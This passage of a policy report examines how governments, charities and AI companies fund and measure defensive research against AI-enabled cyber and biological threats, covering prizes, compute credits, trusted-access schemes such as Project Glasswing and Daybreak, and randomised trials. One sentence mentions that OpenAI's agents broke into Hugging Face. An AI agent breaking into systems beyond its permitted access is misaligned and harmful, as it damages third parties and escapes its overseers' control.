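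ARIA moved the £18 million into software tools that help AI agents and people prove that a program does what it should. Nora Ammann, who had by then taken over as director, explains why in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, and countries had become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified safeguards. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, partly because it no longer expected dangerous dual-use AI to stay out of public hands. It let the first-round physical-systems projects run to their planned end.

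ARIA's decision to stop was a good use of counterfactual reasoning, because the £18 million would have changed little if AI companies were about to develop the same abilities for their own customers. But the decision also affected applicants. ARIA had funded the first group to write proposals, but anyone who prepared one without that support lost the work. A funder that wants to be able to cancel late could promise to pay shortlisted applicants for their time.

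Frequent changes of direction also leave less time for each new plan. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann still had money to allocate to applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that the agency later accepted cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis, which at least spares teams the wait for an annual call. The method's main weakness is that it relies on one person's judgement. Before the programme starts, the director and the agency can write down what evidence would make them stop each part, and have someone outside the programme check for that evidence every six months.

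### Prizes

A prize works best when the organiser can recognise a solution but doesn't know who will find one or how. The AI Cyber Challenge fit this description because the organisers had planted flaws in the software and could check whether each repair worked. DARPA and ARPA-H awarded $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, and the seven teams that reached the final received $2 million each. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The organisers therefore paid out 71 per cent of the money before the final, which allowed teams without rich backers to compete.

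DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found and 25% patched in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, which covers running the finished systems but not the two years of work that went into building them. At that price, organisations that could never pay a specialist to examine all their software could plausibly use such systems regularly.

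Prizes reward whatever the organisers measure. In this contest, a working patch earned more than proof that a flaw existed, so teams had a good reason to work on repairs as well as discovery. A contest that counted only discoveries might have produced better tools for attackers. But winners have little financial reason to keep improving their systems after the final. DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million for teams that adapted their tools to real software, less than 5% of the prize money. A larger share would have been reasonable, because ordinary maintenance is much messier than the contest was.

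Much defensive research is unsuitable for prizes. No judge could verify that a method will keep a future, more capable model aligned. An organiser might still offer a prize for a narrower result, such as a monitor that catches a set percentage of hidden violations, if the judges keep the test cases secret until the contest ends.

### Challenge funds

A challenge fund also starts with a problem, but pays teams before they have solved it. This makes it easier for small companies to take part, but the funder takes on more of the risk. The British government plans a £25 million fund of this kind for AI and cyber security companies as part of its Cyber Shield. AISI's Challenge Fund, despite its name, is closer to an open grant programme because researchers propose their own projects within broad themes.

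Defensive research projects usually fail by producing a good demonstration that no one buys. One remedy is to commit the money in stages and require a user at each stage after the first. With £25 million, a government could pay 40 teams £100,000 each to build a prototype, then ten of them £600,000 each to try it with a hospital or a utility, and finally three of them £5 million each to make it reliable. The government would spend only £4 million before users began testing the prototypes.

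Reserving such a fund for domestic companies can also conflict with its defensive purpose. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that the money will support "UK AI and cyber security innovators", so the fund is partly industrial policy. There are good reasons to want domestic suppliers, such as their being able to fix a tool in a crisis. But if the best tool for protecting hospitals comes from abroad, the fund's managers may have to choose between supporting British business and protecting the hospitals.

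### Computing time and credits

Companies often donate computing time or credits for using their models, which are useful when computing is a project's main expense. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. It suggests studying whether training can improve a model's defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, more than its ability to attack. A doctoral student who already has a salary could start on this immediately, and other researchers could repeat the experiment elsewhere because the models are open-weight.

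Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through British partners. At the time, Nvidia had not explained how it would divide the computing among laboratories.

The largest British example is the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office says it has up to £300 million in backing, but only £100 million is public money. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash.

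Credits are worth less to the lab than cash because it can spend them only on the donor's products, not on a virologist's salary, chemicals or a clinical trial. If the £300 million covers five years, a period the government has not confirmed, the lab would have £20 million in cash and up to £40 million in company support each year. If it would otherwise have spent £5 million a year on AI models, the gift frees £5 million for salaries and equipment. The other £35 million helps only if the lab has enough staff and good experiments to use it on.

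When an AI company donates credits for its models, the gift costs it less than the credits' stated value. If running a model costs the company half of what it charges, £100 million in credits costs it £50 million. The company may also gain paying customers later if researchers build their tools around its models. The credits can still be valuable to the research lab, because the most capable models may be the best ones for the job and the lab might not be able to buy access to them. But a budget should list credits separately and count only those the lab would otherwise have bought.

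When a company donates credits for using its AI models, the terms matter as much as the amount. The credits should last as long as the project, and a price rise should not reduce how much work they cover. The donor should keep old versions of a model available long enough for others to repeat an experiment, and the researchers should be free to publish unflattering results.

### The British package of October 2026

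The biosecurity lab is part of a package announced on 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget. The security part comes to £415 million, from the figures that HM Treasury published:

| Item | Public money | Share | Breakdown, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | 40% | £100m for the lab, £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 29% | Testing, research and technical standards |
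| National Cyber Shield | £60m | 14% | Includes the £25m challenge fund |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | 17% | None |

*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) groups the last two items as cyber defence. The rest of the package includes support for industry, such as another £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. £415 million is therefore a better starting point than the headline figure for estimating what Britain is spending on protection.

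Even £415 million is hard to interpret, because HM Treasury didn't say what period any of the four items covers. If the extra £120 million for AISI covers two years, it almost doubles the institute's annual budget of £66 million. If it covers four years, it adds about 45%. The institute can't hire sensibly until it knows the period.

Much of the money will also pay for running services rather than research. The vulnerability centre, for instance, will use AI tools to look for weaknesses across the economy. The £25 million challenge fund, 6% of the total, is the only part that the announcement explicitly opens to outside competitors. AISI and the biosecurity lab may pass on some of their money as grants, but universities should not assume that they will.

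The balance is more encouraging. About 71% of the money goes to protecting people and computer systems, whichever AI model an attacker uses, and AISI also does some of this work. That differs sharply from the research lists that concentrate on the models themselves. HM Treasury did not explain why biosecurity should receive more than cyber defence. AI-assisted cyberattacks are already common, while an engineered pandemic is less likely but could kill far more people, so either could deserve more money. Publishing the reasoning would let others check it and help the government notice if the reasons changed.

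### The gap between AI safety and cybersecurity

Starting with a meeting in February 2026, the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about independent research on how AI might change cyberattacks. Their white paper, published in July, found a "near-empty space" between the established fields of AI safety and cybersecurity. Charities pay for much of the work on AI safety, while governments and companies pay for most cybersecurity research. Few funders in either field cover the overlap.

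| Funder | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $330m in total by 2023 | Risks from AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $204m by June 2026 | Risks from AI |
| Hewlett Foundation, first programme | $160m from 2014 to 2023 | Cybersecurity policy and institutions |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $100m pledged in 2022 | Civil cyber defence |
| Hewlett Foundation, new programme | $100m pledged for 2026 to 2031 | Emerging technology, with infrastructure protection a priority |
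| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m from 2023 | Partly the overlap between the fields |

The sums cover different periods, and the Paris Peace Forum calls its list illustrative rather than complete. The field also appears to have less funding because the white paper defines it narrowly, as mainly independent research that anticipates what attackers could do. DARPA spent millions on using AI to repair software, which falls outside that main focus. There is fairly good evidence that charities and governments have neglected the narrower field.

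The white paper is less reliable when it estimates that about $1 goes to philanthropic research on AI safety and security for every $400 invested in advancing AI. According to its note, the two amounts are around $200 million and hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but even $100 billion is 500 times $200 million. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, though some of that will be spent in later years. The imbalance is real, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

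Public money has not filled the gap. Governments have set up institutes to test AI models, but many of these institutes do not pay outsiders to do research. According to the white paper, Japan's institute commissions no external research, and Germany's new one has so far funded none. Italy's AI law of 2025 set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the money goes to companies as venture capital. Britain and Canada are exceptions. Canada's research council and its signals intelligence agency jointly fund multi-year projects worth several million dollars each, and researchers can publish the results.

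Researchers told the white paper's team about five practical obstacles:

- **No common approach to threats.** Security specialists start from recorded attacks, while AI safety researchers start from what a model might soon be able to do. They can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same development.
- **Tests that others cannot repeat.** Teams use different exercises and standards of evidence, and models soon master many of the exercises.
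- **Access that depends on developers.** Outside a small circle of approved testers, researchers can study the best models only if the companies let them.
- **Too little computing power.** A model often achieves more when a tester can afford to run it for longer, so a poor laboratory may underestimate the danger.
- **Few careers that combine both fields.** Companies pay more for people with both skills, and universities tend to reward those who stay within one discipline.

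More money would help most with computing and careers, and less with access, which needs a law or an agreement with the companies. Funders should address the first two obstacles together. If they jointly paid for one set of tests and one secure place to run them, results would be easier to compare than if each funder paid for its own.

Funding rules make defensive research harder. Researchers described proposals that reviewers found too applied for a research grant but too immature for an implementation grant. Some changed their plans to suit the available funding instead of working on the gap they thought most important. Funders could have a joint panel of AI and security specialists assess such proposals once, instead of sending them to two panels that each understand only part of their value.

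The Paris Peace Forum is offering to coordinate funders, so it has a stake in finding that they need coordination. Its respondents work in the field and would benefit from more funding. But many of the problems they describe are specific enough to check. For example, a funder can look up how long its last ten grants took and how many of its reviewers had experience in both fields.

### Taking money from AI companies

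The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could soon become one of the largest funders of defensive research. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out four areas for the foundation's first resilience programme: biological threats, cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In biology, the foundation prioritises protection that works against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air. In cybersecurity, it intends to focus on important organisations that cannot afford the defences that large companies buy. Both choices are sensible because markets tend to neglect these kinds of protection.

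When Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, announced the programme in 2026, the foundation was still finalising its first grants, worth more than $130 million. It expected to invest over $1 billion across several programmes in the following year. The $25 billion it has promised over a longer period covers curing diseases as well as resilience, so not all of it is for defence.

The best argument for taking company money is that AI companies create some of the risk and can afford to reduce it. They also own models and computers that researchers cannot get elsewhere. If researchers turn down the money, some of the work will not happen, and some of them may join the companies instead, where they will have less freedom to publish.

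Researchers, like think tanks, may avoid findings that could upset a donor, but the donor's influence on which topics they study may matter even more, and is harder to see. A company can fund excellent work on making its models safer without funding a study of whether it should have released them, so that question can go unanswered even if no one censors research. The Paris Peace Forum makes a similar point about charities. AI safety research grew after 2016 largely because of one foundation, whose strategic preferences shaped fellowships, academic grants and new organisations all at once.

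The seriousness of the conflict depends on the work. A project to improve air filters in schools could take OpenAI's money with little risk, because OpenAI has no commercial interest in the result. The risk is greater for an independent test of OpenAI's latest model. Zaremba wants the foundation to support independent institutions that evaluate models, but much of the foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Evaluators who accept such a grant should at least have enough other income to survive without it. METR's rule of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations is safer.

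One safeguard funders already use is to keep donors out of project selection. When OpenAI gave £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project in February 2026, the money went to projects that had already passed AISI's own selection process. Another safeguard is to pool money from several sources. The AI Safety Fund combines contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with money from charities and an individual donor. Pooling makes it difficult for one company to punish a grantee, but it helps less when a finding would embarrass the whole industry.

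A government could go further with a compulsory levy, charging the largest AI developers a fixed share of their revenue and giving the money to an independent research council. Companies would then pay for the risks they create but could not withdraw the money after a bad result. The government would also have to protect the council from government interference, and a levy would take years to set up. In the meantime, a long grant paid in advance gives researchers some of the same protection.

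Charities can be a more independent source of money, though some have ties to AI companies too. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, gets funding from Coefficient Giving, which recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This did not put Redwood's main income at risk, because OpenAI does not provide it. But Coefficient Giving's main donor had invested in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so an equally critical investigation of Anthropic would be a better test of Redwood's independence.

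Donors' financial ties to AI companies may soon become more common. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of donations at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock market listings. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Even donors who never interfere in research would have less to give if AI companies lost value, perhaps because of a serious accident or a strict new law. A foundation that holds $10 billion of one company's shares and gives away 5% a year can spend $500 million a year, but only $250 million if the share price halves. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares gradually and setting aside the full cost of each grant when they approve it.

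## How to get results to defenders and measure the effect

A grant can pay for a tool that no defender ever uses, and as Moulange puts it, "the tool isn't the defence." If researchers publish a program that detects intruders in hospital networks, hospitals become safer only when their staff install it, learn to use it and stop more attacks. If a company's product doesn't help, the company usually finds out because nobody buys it. Academic and government funders often get no such signal, so they have to check for themselves.

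### From a released tool to a working defence

Moulange advises funders and developers to check that users want a new capability, give them prototypes early and measure how much it helps. With access and training added, this makes five steps that a funder can write into a grant agreement:

1. Find a named user who wants the tool. The user should be able to explain what they use now and why the new tool would be better. Someone also has to pay for it after the grant ends. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology.
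2. Give that user early prototypes. Developers can then fix problems while changes are still cheap, and the user learns how to get the most from the tool. A program that takes a month to set up because of poor instructions should fail at this stage.
3. Arrange secure access and procurement. Government computer systems are slow to change, and a laboratory with classified data may be unable to send it to a commercial AI model. Security approval can start while the prototype is still in testing.
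4. Train the staff and give them time to practise. The British government plans a centre in Manchester to train its cyber and AI specialists, but a small hospital may have one technician who can't leave for a week's course.
5. Measure the change in performance. This requires recording how well the staff do before the tool arrives.

### Who gets access first

Many AI security tools are dual-use, so their developers have to decide who may use them. Differential access means giving vetted defenders earlier or fuller access to AI capabilities than the public gets. *Asymmetry by Design* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025) sets out how this could work for computer security. It argues that developers usually consider how attackers could misuse a capability, but not whether important defenders could use it safely. Attackers may get a similar capability anyway, so withholding it from everyone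 can leave defenders worse off.

The paper describes three approaches, and developers can combine them:

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk ones, such as those open-weight models already have | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little control over misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk ones | Vetted users, in tiers | Slow and complicated vetting |
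| Deny by Default | Those that could give a small group the abilities of a state | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

To choose restrictions for a model, a developer can rate its skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The highest rating counts, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another should get the restrictions for a 5.

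Developers then vet defenders for maturity and criticality. Maturity is the ability to secure and use the tool, and criticality depends on how many people and services rely on the organisation. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends that an applicant have, at a minimum, reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to monitor how its staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents. Audits, security certificates and references can support an application. The developer may also check who owns the organisation and whether it has ties to hostile states.

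In the paper's sample scheme, the makers of major operating systems get almost unrestricted access to the model. Smaller security companies and independent researchers can use it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else uses the model with the ordinary safeguards.

Water utilities, schools and hospitals are likely to be left without access to models. They often lack the money and staff to pass the vetting, and they need help for the same reason. Independent researchers have the skills, but they are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became more dangerous.

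Research results can reach weaker organisations through their suppliers. A company that monitors security for hundreds of customers can pass on the benefits of a restricted model without giving them the model. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* suggests that the US government provide open-source tools, money and technical expertise, and that Congress pay for important non-profit organisations to find and patch their flaws.

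Many of these organisations may not need the most powerful model. *Asymmetry by Design* lists five attacks on critical infrastructure, and misconfigured systems were the main or only problem in each. For example, the attackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote connection that didn't require a second proof of identity. Five chosen examples can't show how common such misconfigurations are, but they suggest that a utility could gain a lot from an ordinary model that checks its settings and a technician who corrects them.

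Vetting also shortens defenders' head start over attackers with open-weight models, which the AI Security Institute estimates at four to seven months. Suppose a hospital supplier gets permission to use a new model after six weeks, then needs three months to buy and install the tool. By the time it starts work, four and a half months have passed. Attackers may already have an equivalent open-weight model, and the supplier has at most two and a half months left. Developers could avoid much of the vetting delay by vetting important defenders before a model is ready. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests that AI companies agree on a standard period of early access, such as 90 days for major software makers to search their own products.

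### Trusted access in 2026

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to the public because it considered existing safeguards too weak. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, for a total of more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an earlier Claude model. In June, Anthropic opened the project to 150 more partners, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*. Under a separate programme, approved security professionals can use Anthropic's other models without some of the usual safeguards.

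OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. In June it offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group of "trusted defenders", according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*. It also began working with security companies that build its tools into their own products, which could help smaller organisations that would never pass the vetting themselves. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* that in September OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits to defenders who couldn't afford Daybreak. Credits help with the price, but a school still needs someone to act on what the model finds.

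OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in the same month, to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's incident response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, so it could presumably use the help at once. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That is heavy use, but it doesn't measure whether NATO's networks became safer.

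OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protection before advanced attack capabilities spread. The argument is sound if open-weight models keep catching up, but it also benefits OpenAI, which sells AI to defenders.

Access for biologists has been harder to arrange. In 2025 Moulange praised Google DeepMind for giving trusted academics its advanced biological tools, but wanted similar access for national biodefence laboratories, where scientists design treatments for anthrax and ways to trace engineered pathogens. OpenAI had said in June that year that it would give vetted institutions more helpful models for biology. AI companies have now promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab access, but the lab is too new for anyone to judge the results. A biological scheme could be smaller than Daybreak because fewer people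 do the work, but it would need stricter vetting because one dishonest user might do far more harm.

### The British government pilots

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first of the two pilots in which British officials used AI to look for weaknesses in government systems. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to search their public code with AI. They chose public code partly because it had passed checks before publication, so they could share it with AI companies after little further review.

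The teams built their own methods. One passed each program through six AI agents, each challenging the findings of the one before. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a flaw after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. Another team ran conventional scanners first and then had a model investigate whether several small weaknesses could be combined in an attack. A third turned its methods into reusable instructions for Claude. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as recent advances, but doesn't list all the models the teams used.

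They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, not counting the time of the staff who checked them. One flaw let an outsider run code on a government project's automated build system by posting a specially written comment. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings. They already knew about some of the 407, and other protections made some harmless, so there were fewer than 407 new dangers.

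The Cabinet Office's figure of over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities covers both pilots, which also helped to detect potential threats. If that total includes the 407 findings, about 600 came from elsewhere, and the announcement gives no breakdown of these by system, model or severity. According to Stan, the AI minister also told the BBC in October that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. These figures measure different things and probably overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

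Neither account of the pilots mentions a comparison group. Without one, we cannot tell how many of the flaws the same staff would have found in a month with conventional scanners. The next phase, which will cover more departments and private code, could easily include a comparison. The centre could randomly assign half of the programs to AI search and half to conventional search, then compare how many serious flaws each method finds per day of staff time.

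The most useful lesson from the first pilot may be that method mattered more than the choice of model. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reports that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if people break the task into well-defined parts. If so, departments that can't get the newest model can still do much of this work. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI spent two weeks using AI to search its own research platform for wrong settings, the kind of weakness that let attackers into the Colonial Pipeline.

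The government now wants to protect more than its own code. The National Cyber Shield is meant to use AI agents to defend critical infrastructure, and officials will explore a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies could try such agents. The planned vulnerability centre will also search the wider economy, and could find problems in thousands of organisations that have never been properly checked. Those organisations would then have to fix whatever it found. Stan points out that the Treasury announced the two programmes without saying when their tools would be in use or how far they would act without human approval.

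### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 known flaws and its engineers can repair 50 a week, so they need 20 weeks to clear the list. If a new AI tool doubles the number of known flaws and nothing else changes, they will need 40 weeks.

| | Flaws found | Repairs a week | Weeks to clear the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Discovery doubles | 2,000 | 50 | 40 |
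| Repair doubles | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Both double | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |

Finding the extra 1,000 flaws can do harm if engineers spend their time on minor ones while a dangerous one goes unfixed, or if someone steals the list. It doesn't by itself make the software weaker, because the flaws already existed.

Sorting the list by danger therefore gets the dangerous flaws repaired much sooner. If 100 of the original 1,000 flaws are dangerous and engineers repair flaws in random order, a dangerous one waits about ten weeks on average. If engineers can identify the dangerous flaws and repair them first, they will finish all 100 in two weeks while working at the same rate.

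Anthropic ran into this problem in Project Glasswing when it used Mythos Preview to search over 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly.

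*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) analyzed Anthropic's public list about five months after the project began and found slow progress. The list contained 2,736 of the 26,153 findings and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. Even the higher one is less than 2% of all findings, although many of those are minor or unconfirmed. Among the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, the list marked about 9% as fixed. It was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

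The list also shows how much the sorting of flaws depends on people. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability information, but others can check the counts against the list.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the project's data from the start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but this doesn't explain why its totals don't match.

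Paying maintainers for their time, or sending them a tested patch with each report, would probably do more good here than another search tool. But rushing to patch flaws that AI has found can itself cause glitches, as Associated Press reporters Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. This risk drew attention in November 2026, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies all had technical failures. The US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

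*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure. Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core parts of a system. Patching is therefore a plausible cause of some outages, but this evidence doesn't prove that a patch for an AI-found flaw caused any particular one.

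If one patch in 200 breaks something, an organisation that installs 50 a week can expect a failure about once a month. At 200 a week, it can expect one every week. If its engineers also cut testing so much that the failure rate doubles, it can expect two a week. A hospital might then lose more working time to patches than to attackers. It can reduce the risk by trying each patch on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo it.

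### What to measure

A programme that rewards only the number of flaws found will get long lists, and one that rewards only fast repairs may get outages. Funders can choose from several measures:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output, such as flaws found or staff trained | People are using the tool | Trivial findings count as much as dangerous ones |
| Time to repair | Weaknesses close sooner | Teams may start with easy flaws or rush their patches |
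| Exercises | Staff can stop a realistic attack | Staff expect an attack, and real ones may differ |
| Randomised trials | The tool caused the improvement | Tasks are short, and attackers don't adapt |
| Real losses | People suffer less harm | Serious attacks are rare and have many causes |

The first four provide increasingly strong evidence about the tool's effect. Real losses matter most, but it is hard to tell why they rise or fall.

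Much of the public evidence is still about output. In June, an NCSC official said that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). This is encouraging, but it is an informal comparison with the past and doesn't cover repair. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws still open 30 days after discovery, counting a flaw as closed only once users have installed the patch. The number of patches that the organisation had to undo should be reported alongside it.

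In an exercise, a friendly team attacks a practice network while the staff defend it. The usefulness of the result depends on what the organisers record. After a large Singaporean exercise in 2025, *AEGIS* (2026) collected ratings of the attack scenarios from 129 participants, as part of research on generating such scenarios with AI. Ratings can help improve the training, but they can't show whether the participants became better defenders. To find that out, the organisers would have to time how long each team took to notice and remove the intruder, with and without a new tool.

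A tool's effect on real losses is difficult to measure, even in a large study. Suppose 5% of hospitals suffer a serious attack each year, and a funder gives a tool to 100 hospitals and compares them with 100 others. If the tool halves the risk, the expected number of attacks in a year is two or three among the hospitals with the tool and five among those without it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The funder will learn more, sooner, from repair times and exercises, but it still needs to record actual attacks.

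### Trials of defensive uplift

Defensive uplift is the measured improvement in defenders' performance that a tool brings. The best way to measure it is to choose at random which defenders get the tool, so that those with and without it are unlikely to differ much in other ways. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's use of this method to test an AI agent that sorts suspected phishing emails.

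Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups. One group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and the reasons for it, with the suspicious emails at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 got emails in the same kind of order but didn't know an AI had sorted them. Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from real ones that Microsoft employees had reported, and earned more for being fast and accurate. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted a false alarm and a missed attack in every queue.

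Bono calculated from the trial that, with the agent's help, analysts would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it considers harmless before a person sees it, although analysts in the trial reviewed all the emails. Under less favourable assumptions, including an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from having fewer emails to read.

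When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the danger 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without AI. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing people the emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. Skipping this step saves time, but an attacker who discovered what kind of email the agent lets through could send thousands more. A security team could guard against this by having someone check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts. The trial didn't include an attacker who adapts, and Microsoft was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

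Other studies have found smaller gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), staff who manage the rules for logging in to company systems were 48% more accurate and 43% faster with an AI agent. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that suggests background information when someone investigates a security alert. Non-experts were 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster with it, though a few made a worse decision after accepting a suggestion.

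None of these three studies tested repair, where the shortage is greatest. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) began to test it in a pilot in which eight doctoral students fixed security flaws. They took an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without, and their repairs passed 50% of the security tests with AI and 44% without. Eight people are far too few to show that AI helps, and the pilot was mainly preparation for a larger study. Still, it is worrying that about half of the tests failed either way. Several participants also found it hard to write a patch themselves, so they relied on an AI assistant whose work they were poorly equipped to check.

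Moulange points out that researchers already test how much AI helps students with laboratory work, and wants similar trials with expert biological defenders. One design would give 40 public health analysts several sets of simulated hospital data, some of which contain the start of an outbreak. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, would have the new detection tool. The researchers would record how soon each analyst raised the alarm about a real outbreak and how often they raised a false one.

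A funder can also run a trial while distributing a tool. If it can supply only 20 of 40 hospitals this year, it can choose the 20 at random and supply the rest next year. The hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison group.

### What a rise in attacks means

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier rate, and AI may have played a part in many of the breaches. The figures alone don't show whether defensive research has failed.

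Suppose attackers used to make 1,000 attempts a month and 20% succeeded, causing 200 breaches. AI then lets them make 8,000 attempts a month, while better defences cut the success rate to 10%. Breaches rise to 800, but would have reached 1,600 without the better defences. Someone who saw only the number of breaches would conclude that the defences had got worse.

The number of reports can also change for other reasons. One attack on a shared supplier may lead dozens of its customers to report a breach. Companies with better detection tools will notice intrusions they used to miss, so a successful research project could increase the number of reports at first.

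Research may also have produced a good defence that few organisations have installed. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks, which suggests that this is common in Britain. But a programme that promised to get its tools into use has to count low adoption among its own failures.

Stronger evidence of failure would be that organisations using a defence suffered as many successful attacks as similar organisations without it. The similarity matters because organisations that install new tools early often have better security anyway. Regulators could help by asking everyone who reports a breach which weakness the attacker used and whether a fix was already available. If most victims had gone months without installing a known fix, the next grant should pay for installation. If no fix existed, there would be a stronger case for more research.

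## What national reviews have proposed and what followed

A research programme can measure its effects well and still end because no minister decided to continue it. Governments often make such decisions after a national review, in which ministers or legislators ask a group of people to study a problem and recommend what the state should do. Reviews of AI have taken four forms:

- **Independent review.** Ministers appoint one or more outsiders for a few months. The ministers choose the question but don't have to accept the answer.
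- **Commission.** This is a larger temporary body with its own staff. Legislators sometimes create one by law.
- **Strategy.** Officials write the government's own plan, often after asking the public for comments. Its proposals are already policy, though they may have no money behind them.
- **Select committee inquiry.** Members of parliament choose the topic and question witnesses. In Britain the government then has two months to respond, as it did for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

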